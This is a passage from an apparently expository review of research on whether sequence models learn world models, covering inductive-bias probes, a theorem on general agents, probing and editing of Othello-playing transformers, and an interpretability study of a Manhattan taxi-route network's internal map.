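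The size of the datasets matters too. With only five positions there are 32 ways to assign the labels, and a copy can learn some of them without tracking the position. If the odd positions get 1 and the even ones 0, the copy only needs to know whether the number of moves other than "stay" is even. Such shortcuts can raise the scores. Very small datasets also raise R-IB, because a copy that has seen few examples tends to give the same answer everywhere. When Vafa and colleagues cut the number of examples in Othello from 100 to 10, the transformer's R-IB rose from 0.70 to 0.86 and its D-IB fell from 0.62 to 0.36. The scores therefore depend on the training recipe as well as the network, and interpreting them requires the comparison with untrained networks.

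### A map that some tasks can't reach

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested whether a network that has clearly learned a map can extend it. The world consists of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Without being given the coordinates, the network was trained only on answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. After it was trained on all seven, its activations formed a recognizable world map.

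Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on questions about them, mixing in old training data so that it wouldn't forget what it had already learned. Examples of one kind of question should be enough for the network to place the new cities on the map and answer all the other kinds. Fine-tuning on angle questions achieved much of this. Fine-tuning on distance questions taught the network to answer those questions about the new cities but didn't help with the other six kinds. When the fine-tuning combined several kinds of question, some of them made the new cities harder to integrate.

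So the same network, with the same map, passes or fails depending on the task chosen for fine-tuning. Failing one task, such as predicting forces, is weak evidence that the state is missing. The random labels in the corridor test are safer because they don't depend on a single task, though they are all answers to yes-or-no questions.

Some evidence suggests that a network can be deliberately trained to represent state better. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) compared standard fine-tuning on Rubik's cubes with a version that first trained the network explicitly on how the cube changes. Linear probes recovered the cube's state better after this extra step.

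### Agents that can reach many goals

The inductive bias probe starts from a network and asks which new tasks it can learn. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from an agent that is already good at many tasks and prove that its choices reveal how its world works. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other.
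- The agent sees the full state. For each history and goal, it chooses one action without randomness.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "eventually reach room 5, then go left", or a choice between several such sequences. The number n is the depth.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. A tester who only asks the agent for its choices can compute an estimate P̂ with

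|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof estimates transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the corridor's floor is slippery, so that trying L in room 3 leads to room 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. The tester gives the agent a goal that involves trying L in room 3 a hundred times. The agent can begin with one action and then has to reach room 2 on at most k of the attempts, or begin with another and then has to reach it on more than k. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so as the tester raises k, the agent's first action changes at about 80. The tester can then estimate P ≈ 0.8 without anyone making the hundred attempts.

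For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.06 at depth 100 and 0.006 at depth 10,000. If the world is deterministic, P is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero, because one of the two options is impossible and an agent that chose it would fail completely.

Richens and colleagues tested agents that break the assumptions, training them in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth the agents could handle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed worlds and to agents that randomize their actions. For such agents in a fully observed world, the proof requires δ to be below one half.

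The theorem doesn't apply directly to sequence models. A model of random walks has no goals, and it has to infer which state a history leads to. In the theorem, the agent is given the state, and only the transitions have to be recovered. Several of the worlds discussed so far also break the theorem's assumption that every state can be reached from every other, because no move leads out of a reject state.

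We can also learn less from the one-step behavior of an agent than from that of a sequence model. Correct next-token predictions after every valid history determine the whole automaton. But Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is perfect at next-step goals may carry no information about the transition probabilities. A sequence model gives a probability for every possible next token, while the agent only chooses an action.

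A taxi model is closer to an agent, because each ride begins with a destination. But the shortest-path model could give good directions and fail the compression test without contradicting the theorem. "Eventually reach this intersection" is a goal of depth one, for which the theorem gives no useful bound. The model never had to visit several places in order or choose which of two plans was more likely to succeed, and the theorem uses goals like those to recover a map.

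## Othello models, whose boards can be read while some of their behaviour fails

Researchers have read the board from inside networks trained on Othello and tested the same networks' moves, and the results seem to conflict. An Othello game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A player places a disc so that it and another disc of the same color enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, then flips every enclosed disc. A player with no such move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

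A single move can flip a disc that has been on the board for forty moves. A network that receives only the list of squares played therefore has to compute each disc's color from the whole game.

### Probes and their controls

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained two transformers to predict Othello moves. Each has eight layers and 512 activations per position, and the vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the center. The "tournament model" learned from about 112,000 games between human players, and the "synthetic model" from 20 million games of random legal moves. On unseen games, the top prediction was illegal in 5.17 percent of positions for the tournament model and 0.01 percent for the synthetic model, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

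To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from a synthetic training set. A network trained on the remaining games still ranked an illegal move first in only 0.02 percent of positions.

They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move. A linear probe only weighs and adds activations, while a non-linear probe has a layer in between that can combine them. The table shows the share of squares each probe misread at its best layer:

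| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Tournament model | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic model | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A linear probe misreads 23.6 percent of squares in the tournament model, only slightly fewer than the 26.7 percent that the same kind of probe misreads in an untrained network, which serves as the control. Always answering "empty" would be wrong on 53 percent. Random weights scramble the list of moves without erasing it, so a probe on the untrained network can still learn which squares have a disc. A non-linear probe does hardly better than a linear one on the untrained network, which suggests that it can't work out the flips by itself. If so, its much lower error on the trained networks must come from their training.

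Even 1.7 percent is about one wrong square per board. For the tournament model, 9.4 percent is six wrong squares.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the networks store the board in a non-linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. They probed the synthetic model again, but labeled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

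Suppose one activation is +1 when C4 holds a disc of the player to move and −1 when it holds an opponent's disc. On Black's turn +1 means black, and on White's turn it means white, so no fixed weight can turn this activation into a color. A non-linear probe can do so by combining it with whose turn it is. A linear probe for color can still tell filled squares from empty ones. If it guesses the colors of the 53 percent of squares that are filled, it gets about 73 percent of all squares right, close to the 75 percent that Nanda and colleagues measured.

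With the new labels, the accuracy of a linear probe rose from 90.9 percent at the first layer to 99.6 percent at the seventh. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found almost the same figures. At 99.6 percent accuracy, the probe gets about one square wrong in every four boards.

Nanda and colleagues' untrained control is less useful than Li and colleagues'. Its accuracy is 34 to 37 percent, lower than the 47 percent from always answering "empty", so the probe probably learned badly. Nanda and colleagues also report a better baseline, which guesses the most common content of each square at each move number and is right 61.8 percent of the time.

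### What an edit adds

An edit to the stored board, like Karvonen's in the chess model, tests whether a network uses what a probe finds. Li and colleagues made such edits in two sets of 1,000 cases:

1. They gave the network part of a game and chose one square to change, for example from white to black.
2. Starting at the fourth layer, they adjusted the activations at the latest move in the direction that most reduced the non-linear probe's error on the changed board.
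3. They let the network compute the next layer, adjusted its activations too, and continued to the last layer.
4. They took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the changed board. They counted the illegal moves among these and the legal moves missing from them.

The adjustment has to be repeated because later layers partly restore the original board. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit. They added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer. The table gives the average number of errors per case:

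| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| One square changed, reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One square changed, unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc flipped (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc erased (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per case therefore means that at least 94 percent of cases had none.

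A sequence test could not produce the result in the second row, because no legal game leads to those boards and so no list of moves can present them to the network. The edit can, and the network's predictions still follow the rules on those boards.

An edit could also succeed by pushing the output directly toward certain moves, without involving a board. This is unlikely here because the probes were trained on boards, not lists of legal moves. Li and colleagues also found that editing only the deepest layers changed the probe's output but left the network too little computation to adapt its moves. The edits work only when later layers can still process the changed board.

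Nanda and colleagues found another direction that marks the discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting it for one of those discs moved the model's predictions most of the way toward those for a board on which the disc had kept its old color. The average error relative to that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

### Boards that a network doesn't use

Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller Othello networks. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, still predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time. A linear probe read the board from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of an eight-layer one.

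They then took two possible next moves and gave the network one of them. At a single layer, they replaced the stored board with the board the other move would produce, and checked whether the network's predictions changed to match. This edit had no useful effect in the one-layer networks, but in a network with four layers and one head it worked about as well as in the eight-layer network.

The failure in one-layer networks occurs because the probe reads the activations after the single layer, when just a linear step remains to turn them into move scores. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, such as an opponent's disc next to one's own, and a linear step can't check combinations. The same reasoning applies to the last layers of a deep network. In the eight-layer network, the edit failed at the last two layers, although the probe was nearly at its most accurate there.

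Hazineh and colleagues also found that their edits worked better early in the game than late, and they suggest that the network may rely on simpler statistics near the end. Nanda and colleagues found something similar when they compared, for each position, the earliest layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about move 30 onwards, the top moves were sometimes all legal at a layer before the probe could read the whole board, and this became more common toward the end. The pattern remained when the probe had to read only 90 percent of the squares correctly, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible.

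Few squares are empty late in the game, and most of them are likely to be legal moves, so a network can often do without the full board. It still makes some use of the board, though. In 1,000 end-game cases, Nanda and colleagues reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11 by editing all layers. Hazineh and colleagues edited only one layer at a time, which may be why they saw a weaker effect.

The probes also became less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues leave open whether the network stops computing the full board because it has an easier way to find legal moves, or uses the easier way because the board is hard to compute. Their labels may also contribute to the drop in accuracy. They assign "mine" and "yours" by whether the move number is odd or even, but a pass has no token, so the labels are reversed after a pass.

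### Many small rules

A person following a game updates the board after every move. An eight-layer transformer can't do this for 60 moves, because each update depends on the previous one. In small worlds, a model can take a shortcut by combining transition tables in pairs, but in Othello this would require a table entry for every possible board.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from a summer research program, argues that the model trained on synthetic games adds up many local rules that are usually right. In one example, if someone has played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are filled, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". If B4 or C4 is really "mine", later layers have to correct the mistake. A probe applied at each layer shows squares switching back and forth as these corrections occur.

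The interim report finds a similar structure in the step from board to moves. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that make a move legal, about 17 for each playable square. The researchers looked for individual neurons that are active when any of a group of patterns for one square is present. They scored each neuron with F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and lower for a neuron that misses patterns or is active without one. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Neurons in three of the eight layers covered 75.2 percent of all patterns at that threshold and 90.6 percent at a threshold of 0.9.

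To see whether these neurons matter, the researchers switched them off one at a time. In the middle layers, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percent. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15 percent, so the neurons there normally lower it. The researchers suspect that these last-layer neurons even out the probabilities, since every legal move is equally likely in random games. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners and edges are rarely legal early on.

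One neuron could have a small effect because many rules overlap or because the neuron hardly matters. The researchers can't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. They proposed rebuilding the network by hand from the rules they found, which would be a much stronger test.

Later work has continued the search for rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which came from a bachelor's thesis project, describes rules for flips along a line. Each rule applies when a given number of "mine" discs lie in one direction before a "yours" disc. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) use decision trees to identify neurons that encode the game's rules, so researchers don't have to find them by hand.

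Recovery of the world depends only on which continuations the network accepts, so a network that uses local rules can still recover it. Recovery could fail, though, when two games reach the same board in different ways and trigger different rules. If the corrections are incomplete, the network will treat the two histories differently, and the compression test looks for such differences.

### The same two networks in the boundary test

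Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction tests to Li and colleagues' two trained networks, with these results:

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Tournament model | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model's 0.98 is strong evidence because the test is strict. Among 1,000 random games, two rarely reach the same board after the opening, so most of the tested histories are short and about 55 moves remain. By the calculation used earlier for the taxi models, a score of 0.98 would mean a disagreement on about one token in 80,000. The test gives less evidence about histories that differ for 30 moves before reaching the same board, since random games almost never provide such pairs.

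By the same calculation, disagreement on one token in 350 would be enough to bring the score below 0.01, so we can infer little from the tournament model's 0.00 about how bad the model is.

The acceptance threshold of 0.01 also affects the two networks differently. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so each has a probability of at least 1/60, or about 0.017, because there are only 60 playable squares. An ideal predictor of random games therefore accepts all legal moves. An ideal predictor of tournament games gives many legal but bad moves less than 0.01 and so appears to reject them, just as the taxi model trained on shortest paths appears to reject legal turns. This probably explains part of the low recall, but it can't explain the 5.17 percent of positions in which the tournament model's top prediction was illegal.

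The detour test avoids the threshold. With the same two kinds of detour as on the taxi rides, these shares of games stayed legal:

| Network | Detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament model | random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Tournament model | lowest-ranked | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic model | random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
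| Synthetic model | lowest-ranked | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The tournament model's perfect score without detours is less impressive than it looks, because if the network always plays its top move from the standard opening, as in the taxi experiment, every game without detours is the same. At an error rate of 5.17 percent per move, only about 4 percent of varied 60-move games would contain only legal moves.

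Vafa and colleagues overstate slightly in writing that the model fails immediately when detours begin. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each move, about 55 percent of 60-move games have none. Since 66 to 70 percent of games stayed legal, roughly a quarter to a third of those with a detour must also have stayed legal, perhaps because some detours came late. The synthetic model is not quite perfect either, since its eight scores with detours average 0.98, below the 0.994 expected from an error rate of 0.01 percent per move.

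### Seven language models and no probe

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello games, among them GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama 2, and compared the models with each other. For each pair, they learned a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to the other's and measured how similar the results were. The scores ranged from 69 to 97 percent, and Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learned similar features of the board. (The abstract gives "up to 99% accuracy", which is higher than any score in the table.)

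The similarity scores are weaker evidence that a model represents the board than a probe with a control, because they don't involve the board. Two models trained on the same games could resemble each other because both encode the move number and the squares played, and the table has no untrained pair for comparison. Each model in the table was trained on only 20,000 games, and the ones trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move in 27 to 38 percent of positions. Bart and Mistral had the highest similarity, 97.2 percent, although about a third of each model's top moves were illegal.

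Yuan and Søgaard's tests of legal moves are more informative. After training on all the synthetic games, every model's top move was illegal in fewer than 0.1 percent of positions. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was 2.8 to 6.2 percent. If a model reads its own first move before choosing the second, the error rate for two moves should be only about twice the rate for one. The much larger increase suggests either that the models' own moves lead them into harder positions or that the two-move task tests something else.

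### Which explanations fit

The most important explanation is that the evidence comes from different networks. The accurate linear probes and the small rules describe the synthetic model, and Li and colleagues' error counts for edits appear to as well. That model also passes the boundary and detour tests. The tournament model fails those tests, and its board is also harder to read, with six wrong squares instead of one. Vafa and colleagues write that the two networks perform similarly on the older tests, but in Li and colleagues' figures the tournament model's illegal-move rate is about 500 times higher.

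The synthetic model saw almost 180 times as many games as the tournament model, so the networks differ in the amount of training data as well as its kind. Yuan and Søgaard's results suggest that the amount matters. Their GPT-2's top move was illegal in 5.6 percent of positions after training on all the tournament games. With 200,000 synthetic games, more than the tournament set contains, the rate was 13.6 percent, and with 2 million it was still 10.4 percent. These rates aren't strictly comparable, since random games reach more varied positions than tournament games do, but training on random games is clearly not enough by itself to make the error rate low. A fair test would train both kinds of network on the same number of games and compare their compression scores.

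A board can be readable but unused, as the one-layer networks and the last layers show. The synthetic model does use the board in its middle layers, where edits change its moves as predicted. The evidence for the tournament model is weaker. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded the effect on the probability of the top move. In the synthetic model, nearly all the effect came from the squares that made the move legal. In the tournament model, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense for a network that predicts good moves. So the tournament model also seems to use its internal board, but these are examples without error counts, and a network that uses a board with six wrong squares could still make illegal moves. Another probe might also read this board better, as a probe for "mine" and "yours" did for the synthetic model.

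Some evidence fits the idea that legal moves require only part of the board. A move is legal if it encloses discs in at least one of eight directions, so once one direction makes it legal, the discs in the other seven don't affect its legality. In their later study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to output the board. When the networks got the board wrong, their output often had the same legal moves as the true board, which suggests that they had kept mainly what the next move requires. The late-game results of Nanda and colleagues also fit this idea.

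A network that tracked only the current legal moves would fail on longer continuations. The synthetic model does not, and in most positions a probe can read nearly the whole board from it, which is far more than it needs to predict the next move.

The small rules explain how an eight-layer network can track the board almost perfectly and still occasionally make a mistake. They would also explain the tournament model's failures if it had learned too few rules, or rules that hold only in positions typical of good play. The synthetic model can't show whether it did, but the same search for pattern neurons in the tournament model would show whether the missing patterns match its illegal moves.

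Fine-tuning and probing measure different things about the same network. A probe is trained on correct boards and can ignore everything else in the activations, such as the order of the moves. In the inductive bias probe, a copy of the network is retrained on only 100 random labels and may use any of that information to fit them. The copy can then give different answers for two games that reach the same board, even though a probe reads the board correctly after both. This would explain why the Othello networks scored well below 1 on that test although nearly all their top moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe's score can mislead a tester who looks for black and white in a network that stores "mine" and "yours", which can't happen with their scores.

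## Looking inside the Manhattan model

The taxi model trained on random walks failed the compression test for half of its states, and the street map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes was tangled. As with the Othello networks, we can't tell from its behavior alone whether the network has a bad map or a good one that it sometimes misreads. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the inside of the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, which has 48 layers with 1,600 activations per position in each layer, and found a nearly complete map of Manhattan.

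### Reading the position and changing it

To find how the network stores an intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged its activations over training rides that pass through that intersection, then subtracted the average over all positions. This gave one direction in activation space for each intersection. They read the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was nearest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was right 99.7 percent of the time on rides not used to compute the averages, compared with 98.1 percent for a linear probe. In a larger test in which 4,497 intersections occurred, accuracy was at least 90 percent for 99.6 percent of them.

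The network may not use a position that can be read from its activations, so the researchers also edited the position. In the "teleportation" test, two intersections X and T are each one move from the same destination, but the move differs. The taxi goes to X. At layer 11, the researchers subtract the direction for X from the activations and add the one for T. If the network uses the stored position, it should output the move from T to the destination, even though the moves in its input lead to X.

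On 200 such scenes, the edit worked in 93 percent of cases. Without it, the network never chose T's move, and when the edit used the directions of random intersections, the network chose T's move in 8 percent of cases. Across all 24,877 possible scenes, 94 percent of the 4,202 testable intersections passed in more than half of their scenes. Edits using the directions found by averaging worked much better than edits using the linear probe's directions, which reached at most 59 percent.

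This is strong evidence that the network acts on the stored position, but weaker evidence about how it represents the streets, because the destination is only one move away. A network that represented T's exits and the destination's rough direction could usually pick the right exit.

### Streets, past positions and the way to the goal

An automaton needs transitions as well as states, so Beckmann and colleagues first checked whether an intersection's direction contains its legal exits. They passed the direction through the network's final output step and counted every move with a probability above 1 percent as legal. At layer 31, this gave exactly the right set of exits for 99.4 percent of intersections.

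They then tested where the exits lead, in two ways:

- In the steering test, they added an intersection's direction to otherwise averaged activations, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection came first for 76.6 percent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent.
- In the probing test, they trained one linear probe per compass direction to predict the next intersection from the activations during a ride. For intersections left out of the training, the probes were right 89.2 percent of the time, and probes trained on shuffled answers were right 0.03 percent of the time.

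The steering test is closer to what we want to know because the network itself has to work out the next intersection, but it is less stable. In a smaller network, the share of streets for which the right answer was in the top five fell from 59 to 32 percent between training steps 30,000 and 300,000, while the probing score rose from 72 to 83 percent. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that steering can confirm that streets are present but that a failure is weak evidence that they are absent, perhaps because the test gives the network only one past position to work with. The probes have the opposite weakness, because they can find a linear map from one intersection to its neighbor in the activations even if the network never computes it.

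The network normally uses many past positions. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing the stored positions at earlier moves cut the accuracy of reading the current position from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Keeping only the last six gave 91.7 percent. Keeping all the positions but removing the information about which moves the taxi had made gave 99.0 percent. So the network mostly carries a position forward, somewhat as an automaton does, although a transformer could instead compute the position afresh from the whole list of moves.

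The state also includes the destination, and the network handles it separately. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in the activations where the angle corresponds to the compass direction of the goal, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set this "goal compass" to a direction of their choice, the taxi traveled that way over the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, the network reached goals 18 to 32 moves away on 23 percent of rides instead of 94 percent, but more than 99 percent of its moves remained legal. Another direction in the activations is active when the taxi has arrived. Adding it when the taxi was elsewhere made the network end the ride in the wrong place.

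These findings cover a case that the distinction test almost never checks, in which two taxis are at the same intersection but have different destinations. The end token separates those states, and the network has a dedicated signal for when to use it.

### Thousands of intersections in a small space

A network with 1,600 activations can't give each of 4,516 intersections a direction at right angles to all the others. It can still store them if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The taxi network packs the directions tightly, with 244 dimensions accounting for 90 percent of the variation among them. The angle between a direction and its nearest neighbor averages 48 degrees.

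At that angle, a taxi at one intersection also activates the neighbor's direction at about 67 percent of the strength, so the correct intersection leads by only a third of its own signal. That lead is about 170 at a signal strength of 509, the level to which Beckmann and colleagues raised weak signals in their repairs, and about 57 at 171, the median in the worst group of failures. Typical noise along an intersection direction is around 50, and with thousands of competing intersections, one may well receive enough noise to overtake the correct one.

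Which competitor wins matters as much as how often this happens. The intersections fall into 104 groups with the same legal next moves, and 91 percent of them have a direction closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. Each intersection counts toward its own group's average, which inflates the figure a little. Confusing two intersections in the same group doesn't immediately produce an illegal move. In the five-room corridor, for example, a network that mistakes room 3 for room 4 still makes a legal next move, because both rooms allow left and right.

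The protection covers only the next move, because rooms 3 and 4 allow different continuations. To avoid a later error, the network has to find the right position again, and its record of past positions helps it do so. On difficult rides, a wrong intersection was the most active one in 1.5 percent of steps, and the network recovered within five moves in about two thirds of those cases.

Vafa and colleagues' later study found the same tendency to group states by their legal moves and treated it as a shortcoming. The taxi network groups states this way but also has a detailed map. The groups seem to form before the map during training. After 1,500 steps, the smaller network's intersection averages gave the exact set of legal moves for 87 percent of intersections, but only 9 percent of intersections could be read with 90 percent accuracy. By step 10,000, these figures had risen to 99 and 71 percent.

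### Where the illegal moves come from

Vafa and colleagues drew their tangled map from rides between random pairs of intersections, which are a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training-style rides. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test, the network reached the goal on 81 percent of rides and made an illegal move on 8.5 percent. In roughly half of the failed rides, therefore, the network made no illegal move but stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves.

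The illegal moves cluster on long rides that are still far from their goal. States in which the taxi has made at least 60 moves and has at least 20 left make up 0.1 percent of states in training-style rides and 5.4 percent in the random-pair test, where they account for 57 percent of the rides that leave the map. In these states the position signal is much weaker, and noise grows with the length of the ride.

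Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by what the activations looked like just before. They also subtracted the noise among the intersection directions, leaving the correct signal in place, and measured how much of the probability of illegal moves disappeared:

| Before the illegal move | Share of cases | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with a similar direction is most active | 25% | 80% |
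| The right intersection is most active, but others add illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| A wrong intersection with an unrelated direction is most active | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop is active | 16% | 74% |

They could also cause the fault. When they weakened the position signal and added noise to states in which the network had located the taxi correctly, it began to make illegal moves. This supports their explanation better than the correlations with ride length alone do.

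The explanation also covers errors under detours. With a 75 percent chance of an adversarial detour at each step, 25.6 percent of rides contained an illegal move. A single forced move disturbed the position signal no more than a move the network chose. But forced moves tend to lead away from the goal, so repeating them produces the long, far rides on which the signal is weak.

### What lowered the compression score

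Beckmann and colleagues read the taxi's position from inside the network at the end of both histories in 146 compression pairs. The position was correct every time, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. The failures must therefore have arisen after the continuations began or from something other than the position.

The experiment that kept the histories fixed and moved the destination farther away supports the first possibility. As the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, both histories remained correctly readable in 419 of 420 cases. Across seven distance bands, the score fell as illegal moves increased, with a correlation of −0.957. In a separate sample of 21,000 continuations from the compression test, about 28 percent left the map. At that rate, about eight of a pair's 30 continuations would leave the map, and each of those passes only if the network also accepts the same illegal move after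 the other history.

Beckmann and colleagues then added the direction for the taxi's true intersection at layer 11 after every move. The compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691, the share of random-pair rides that stayed on the map from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success with detours from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. The later layers can evidently use a more accurate position. But the researchers had to supply that position, and the model still failed the compression test on 31 percent of pairs.

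Slips in position can't fully explain the low compression score. A smaller network that Teoh and colleagues trained on the same random walks for six passes slips about a third as often, yet its score is 0.523, practically the same as the larger network's. Other possible causes are legal moves with a probability near the 0.01 threshold and the length of the rides. The test allows sequences of 128 tokens, but the larger network has no trained position vectors beyond about 100 moves. In the farthest band, the 12 moves of history and a median continuation of 85 moves already come close to 100.

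A correct reading at the end of two histories also doesn't mean that the network is in the same state after both. The nearest average can be the same even if one signal is weaker, and the network can look back at a different series of past positions in each case. If everything it used were identical, it would give each continuation the same probability after both histories. A low compression score therefore still correctly identifies a network that treats equivalent histories differently, but for this network it doesn't show that the internal map is bad.

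### The networks that lack a good map

The same measurements give a very different result for the two networks trained on shortest paths. The table includes Teoh and colleagues' two smaller networks, one trained only to predict the next token and one also trained to predict its own next internal state. Lower error in steering the goal direction is better.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks | Random walks, smaller | Random walks, smaller, next-latent |
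|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Teleportation works in over half the scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Streets, by probing | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Error in steering the goal direction | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° | 17.3° | 17.6° |
| Rides that stay on the map | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
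| Compression | 0.101 | 0.054 | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The shortest-path networks track direction well enough for ordinary efficient rides, but they lack a precise map. The sequence tests and the activations both support this conclusion.

The 12.7 percent figure may make the shortest-path network look worse than it is, because it counts only intersections that the averages read correctly at least nine times in ten. In a separate experiment on this network, a linear probe was right 92.3 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for the averages. Vafa and colleagues' own probe had reached 91 percent. The position is therefore mostly present in the network. But editing succeeded in only 20.5 percent of scenes with the probe's directions and 35.5 percent with the averages, so there is little sign that this network relies on either one the way the random-walk network does. If we had used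 only the probe, we would have rated the two networks nearly equal.

The last row also helps in judging the size of Teoh and colleagues' improvement. They reported compression scores of 0.65 and 0.71 on pairs at most 50 steps apart. With Vafa and colleagues' original procedure, the scores are 0.523 and 0.556, hardly better than the old network's.

The evidence that the random-walk network has a good map comes from a single recent study, and most of its detailed experiments concern one network in a world with deterministic moves. The study doesn't overturn Vafa and colleagues' result as they defined it, because the network still produces rides that the streets don't allow and so has not recovered the language. Their statement that the network's behavior is "very far from recovering the true street map" goes further than that result if we read it as a claim about what the network has learned.

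### Structural match and use

Whether the random-walk network "has" a world model therefore depends on the criterion. One candidate is structural match, where relations among the activations mirror relations in the world. This alone is too easy to satisfy, because five coins match the five rooms of the corridor if we can choose which coins count as neighbors. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that a match can help determine what something represents only if the system uses it, which requires the match to be usable. *Structural representations* starts from the everyday version of this idea, in which we explain a traveler's success by pointing to the map.

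Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn the idea into conditions that experimenters can check. Let α be the process that turns a situation w in the world into the network's input, f₁ the network's computation up to some layer, and g a simple reading of the activations there, such as a linear one. The network contains a model of a property φ of the world if, at least approximately,

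φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

For the taxi, φ(w) is the current intersection, and g picks the intersection with the nearest average. The model is "learned" if no equally simple function can compute φ from the input, and "emergent" if none can compute it from the output. It is "causal" if its value determines some of the network's behavior. Researchers can test this by changing the value.

The conditions exclude some tempting evidence, such as coordinates found in the activations. On a perfect grid, a taxi's coordinates are the sum of its starting point and its moves, so finding them may reflect the data more than the training. Beckmann and colleagues could predict latitude and longitude from the trained network's intersection averages with an R² of 0.988, but an untrained network gave about 0.5. They also didn't show that the network uses these coordinates. The exact intersection is better evidence.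 A probe on an untrained network found it only 10 percent of the time, and the set of legal next moves can't identify it, because there are only 104 such sets. Teleportation also shows that the network's representation of the intersection affects its output.

Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network meets the conditions of structural match and use. Their evidence for the match covers both intersections and streets, but their evidence for use comes mainly from teleportation. The evidence that the network's choices depend on its representation of streets is therefore weaker than the evidence that they depend on its representation of positions.

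Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition deliberately separates having a model from performing well. They give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the list of moves in a table. Such a table can meet Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovery if it lists the legal continuations of every game, but it has no model by the first definition. The taxi network is the reverse case, because it has a map and uses it, but its language is still wrong. Li and colleagues' definition also covers only the current state and leaves the effects of actions to later work, so the street tests go beyond it.

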